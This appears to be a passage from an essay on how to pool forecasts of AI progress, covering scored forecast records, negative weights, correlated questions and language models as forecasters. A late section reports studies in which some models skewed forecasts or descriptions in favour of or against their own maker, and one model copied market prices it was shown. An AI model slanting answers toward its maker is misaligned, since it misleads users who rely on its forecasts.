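In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

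| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
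| Effects on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

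The timing of the scoring slightly exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd published in October, before the deadline for the 2026 questions. If a quantity only goes up, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong early, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

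The ranking of the groups also depends on the question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives each group's median forecast of when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched top human forecasters. Although that falls short of beating them, all three dates now look too late, and the superforecasters' date looks the closest.

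*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests on AI benchmarks, which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began running in 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it even more. An aggregator who gave experts negative weight because of those contests would have done so to one of the better-performing groups in 2025 and 2026.

Forecasts of AI progress have not consistently erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions about right overall.

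The forecasts of fastest AI progress now come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It puts the chance at 35–65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are forecasts, so they can't serve as evidence that groups expecting slower progress are wrong.

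In their update, they do report that one of their own forecasts missed. They infer, mainly from the evaluation group METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

### Slow or backwards

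An aggregator can tell a slow group from an anti-predictive one by comparing the group's forecasts with the outcomes across many questions. A slow group's forecasts are too low, but they are still higher on questions where the outcome is higher, unlike an anti-predictive group's.

No published scoring of AI forecasts seems to report this correlation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives enough numbers to calculate it for three benchmarks:

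| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35%, or 45% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the benchmarks have two starting scores. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the survey gave respondents 35% for Cybench because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model.

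The forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.99, but that is mostly because everyone knew roughly where each benchmark started. Comparing forecast gains with actual gains is a fairer test. That correlation is −0.59 with the lower starting scores, which looks anti-predictive, and +0.80 with the higher ones. Three questions are too few to show whether the forecasts were anti-predictive, especially when the sign depends on which starting scores are used.

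The same numbers show a bias more clearly. All three forecasts were too low, by 11 percentage points on average, and adding a constant corrects that kind of error. Reversing the forecasts would have given an impossible result. Respondents expected the OSWorld score to rise by 35.5 points, and a fall of the same size would put it at −11%.

Other evidence also points to slowness. Most forecasters expected large gains on benchmarks and small effects on GDP and jobs, and both happened, so they could tell fast-moving quantities from slow ones. They have also revised their views in the right direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later, after a period of fast progress. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and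 from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If a pool had given these groups negative weights, these increases would have lowered its estimate.

The record for language models is much larger. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and asked six models whether specific advances would happen by a given date. The models were right about half the time. The worst, LLaMA 3.3, was right 45.3% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be luck over thousands of questions.

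Reversing LLaMA's answers would give 54.7%, still worse than always answering "no" (57.0%). The question design may also explain the low score. Each "yes" question describes a result that a paper later reported, often in a leading journal, and each "no" question is an altered version of such a result. In one example about opioid drugs, GPT-5.4 rejected the real finding because it was so narrow and accepted the altered one. As with Douven's popular Manifold statements, a reversal that helps on questions selected this way would probably fail on ordinary ones.

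### Why thirty questions can count as two

Faster chips, larger training runs and better training methods raise scores on most benchmarks together. Because the outcomes all depend on the pace of AI progress, 30 misses are much weaker evidence than 30 independent misses would be.

If every pair of n results has the same correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

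independent results. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about two. More questions hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/r, and even 1,000 questions would still count as two. The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI forecasts. At 0.2, the 30 questions would count as 4.4, and at 0.8 as 1.2.

If a group underestimated AI progress on nearly all its questions over 18 months, this mainly shows that progress in that one period was faster than the group expected. A group with no bias in either direction would underestimate progress on both of two independent questions a quarter of the time.

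The formula applies to a group's average miss. The correlation across questions is less affected, because a faster pace can raise all the outcomes without changing their order. But that correlation measures only whether a group can tell which benchmarks will move fastest, and the date of a milestone such as human-level AI depends on the overall pace. To find out whether a group is anti-predictive about the pace, the aggregator would need to check, over several periods of faster and slower progress, whether the group forecast more progress before the slower ones. Only a few such periods have been scored, each with different people and questions.

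### When one group says 2028 and another 2047

Lifland and colleagues give a chance of 35–65%, which implies a median of roughly 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 about a similar milestone, and the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel's milestone is AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The definitions differ, and the panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, but for simplicity we can treat both groups as dating the same event.

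With weights of 1.3 on the fast group and −0.3 on the slow one, the linear pool gives

1.3 × 2028 − 0.3 × 2047 = 2022

which is already past. The pool moves away from 2028 by 0.3 times the gap of 19 years, or almost six years, when only a year or two remain. If 2028 means the middle of the year, a weight of −0.08 is already enough to put the milestone before the end of 2026.

The pooled date also moves in the wrong direction when superforecasters respond to news. If they see rapid progress and move their date earlier, from 2047 to 2040, the pooled date moves later, from 2022 to 2024.

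Aggregating the time remaining avoids forecasts of dates in the past. At the end of 2026, the fast group expects to wait 1.5 years and the slow group 20.5. The aggregator takes the logarithm of each wait, applies the weights and converts back. The resulting wait is always positive, just as a log-odds pool always gives a valid probability.

| Treatment | Pooled date |
|---|---|
| Average the calendar years | Start of 2038 |
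| Weights of 1.3 and −0.3 on calendar years | 2022 |
| Average the logarithms of the waits | Mid-2032 |
| Weights of 1.3 and −0.3 on the logarithms | September 2027 |
| Move the slow date five years earlier, then average the years | Mid-2035 |
| Cut the slow wait to a third, then average the logarithms | Early 2030 |

The result in the fourth row is at least possible, but a negative weight still moves the pooled date in the wrong direction when forecasters respond to news. If superforecasters move their date earlier, to 2040, the pooled date becomes a month later.

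The last two rows correct the slow group's forecasts and keep its weight positive. The five years and the one-third are only examples. Cutting the wait proportionally seems better than subtracting a fixed number of years, because a group that is five years late on a 20-year forecast is unlikely to be five years late on an 18-month one. Todd applies the same kind of correction in the other direction to company leaders, reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

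*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would move the range to roughly August 2027 to autumn 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's own contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Rescaling the timeline kept the scenario useful, but the right amount of rescaling changed within a year.

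Whether a pool should forecast a date earlier than its fastest contributor's depends on who else is in it. On FrontierMath, even forecasters who were bolder than most were far too low, so a pool of them needed to forecast above its own range. Company leaders and *AI 2027*, however, erred on the fast side. Suppose a leader expects a product in 6 months, an expert expects it in 36, and it takes 12. Positive weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then give exactly 12. An aggregator who can add a contributor that tends to be too fast may not need to give negative weight to one that tends to be too slow.

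### Language models whose information is old

A model whose training data end before a burst of progress may forecast as if the burst hadn't happened. Wu and colleagues' models forecast that scientific advances would come later than they did, with a median error of 4 to 26 months depending on the model. In one example, the models forecast when the best score on a computer-use benchmark, which was 79.6% in April 2026, would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than all the models had forecast.

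Part of this lateness comes from how the dataset was made. Suppose a forecaster predicts two advances for 2028, and one arrives in 2026 and the other in 2030. The forecaster is right on average, but a dataset that ends in March 2026 can contain only the first, so the forecaster looks two years late.

The age of the training data doesn't explain the differences between models either. GPT-4o's data end in October 2023 and LLaMA 3.3's in December 2023, but GPT-4o's median error was 26 months and LLaMA 3.3's was 4 months.

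The obvious remedy is to give the model newer information. Wu and colleagues let models search the web for anything published before their cutoff dates, using a random sample of 500 of the advances. This raised GPT-5.4's score for dates by 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the exact month. Unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44, but part of that gain came from looking up the answer, since the model could find the paper reporting the advance. Someone forecasting today can give a model information up to the present. People need current information too, as respondents to the Cybench survey started from a score that was ten points out of date.

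If future advances resemble those in the record, subtracting a constant number of months from the models' dates would remove their remaining lateness, but it would not add information. Most of the dates fell on a few values, and a model that gives nearly the same date to everything should get a low weight because it has little to contribute after any correction. Wu and colleagues' models did better on AI advances than in most other fields, so the right weight for them here may be higher than their overall scores suggest.

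### Language models that repeat human forecasts

A model that has read a survey of experts may repeat the survey's median. Suppose the median is 2047, and three models trained on articles about the survey forecast 2046, 2047 and 2049. An equal-weight pool of these four forecasts and one from a group that expects faster progress effectively gives the survey 80% of the weight.

There is good evidence that models copy forecasts they can see. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench, found one model whose predictions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The evidence is less direct for forecasts absorbed during training, because the similar errors that Spiro found could also come from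 other kinds of shared data or from the yes-or-no questions themselves.

If models purely copy a survey, the survey and its copies should count as one contributor and split one share of the weight. In the example, if the faster group gets half the weight, the survey and each of the three models get an eighth. Giving a copy negative weight isn't justified, because a copy with random changes is like the bakery's assistant, whose best weight was exactly zero.

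A negative weight would be right if a model exaggerated the survey's error, for instance by repeating the survey's reasoning while also missing a year of news. In that example, though, giving the model the news would correct the cause without requiring an estimate of how large the exaggeration is.

Most weak models can simply be left out. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus questions from the summer of 2026. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Keeping only the ten best bots reduced the gap to 0.26 points, which is easily within the noise, without giving any bot a negative weight.

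These were ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on such questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success fades on other types. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same doubt about long-range questions on human-level AI, for crowds as well as models. Weights fitted to questions about elections and interest rates may not suit a question about 2047. The review also describes how the forecasting team Samotsvety combines its members' forecasts, which is to drop the extremes and take the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This is a log-odds pool with equal weights, so no forecast gets a negative weight.

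### Language models that favor their maker

A model that forecasts AI progress is also forecasting how well its maker will do. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the answers in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would pop within five years and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was their maker, Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

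The company might legitimately matter to an investor, so a second test asked a question whose answer should not depend on the company. Models read a tweet arguing that language models won't lead to human-level AI, with one company tagged at the end, and estimated the chance that any company would get there using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher chances when the tagged company was Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones when it was Google.

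Betley and colleagues caution that they developed many of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank the companies' models fairly. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found partiality in other models too, by comparing how they describe controversies about their own maker and about other companies. On a scale where zero means equal treatment, Grok 4.20 scored +0.183 and GPT-5.5 +0.031. That study covers descriptions of past events, though, and a model could play down a scandal without distorting a forecast.

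The remedy here is bias correction. An aggregator can ask the question without naming a company, or ask it once for each company and average the answers. The difference between answers to the different versions of the question gives an estimate of the bias, which can be subtracted if the name has to stay in. The direction of the bias varies between models, so no single rule would suit them all. Neither experiment shows that a model's forecast is wrong when no company is mentioned. A bias towards fast progress might even have helped over the past 18 months, when most people underestimated the pace of progress.

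### When a negative weight might be worth trying

There is still an argument for giving the slowest group a small negative weight. If every group in the pool updates too slowly on news about AI, and the slowest updates least, then a wide gap between the slowest and fastest groups suggests that the fastest has not updated enough either. The slowest group exaggerates an error that the others share, which is also why Eli received a negative weight next to Dana.

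A related argument can give negative weight to a group's own past forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Someone who expected another revision of the same size and direction would double the new date and subtract the old one, which gives early 2027 and puts a weight of −1 on the old forecast. As with extrapolated polls, this works only if the trend continues. A forecaster who uses all the available news should be as likely to revise one way as the other, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they expected to update in both directions.

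Either argument gives the sign of the weight before anyone looks at the scores, which is an advantage over Douven's nine negative weights, whose signs came from the fit. An aggregator who wants to try a negative weight should first write down the sign and the reason for it, then apply the weight to the logarithm of the time remaining. A weight of −0.1 on the slow group and 1.1 on the fast one moves the pooled date only from mid-2028 to about February 2028, so little is lost if the reasoning is wrong.

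The test has to use questions that people answer after the weight is fixed. It should compare the negative weight with a weight of zero and with a rescaled version of the slow group's forecasts, since rescaling may achieve the same improvement more safely. New questions about the same six months add little, because they depend on the same pace of progress. If each half-year counts as two independent questions, it would take five years to collect the 20 needed to detect even a contributor who is wrong 80% of the time. The faster group expects the milestone to arrive long before then.
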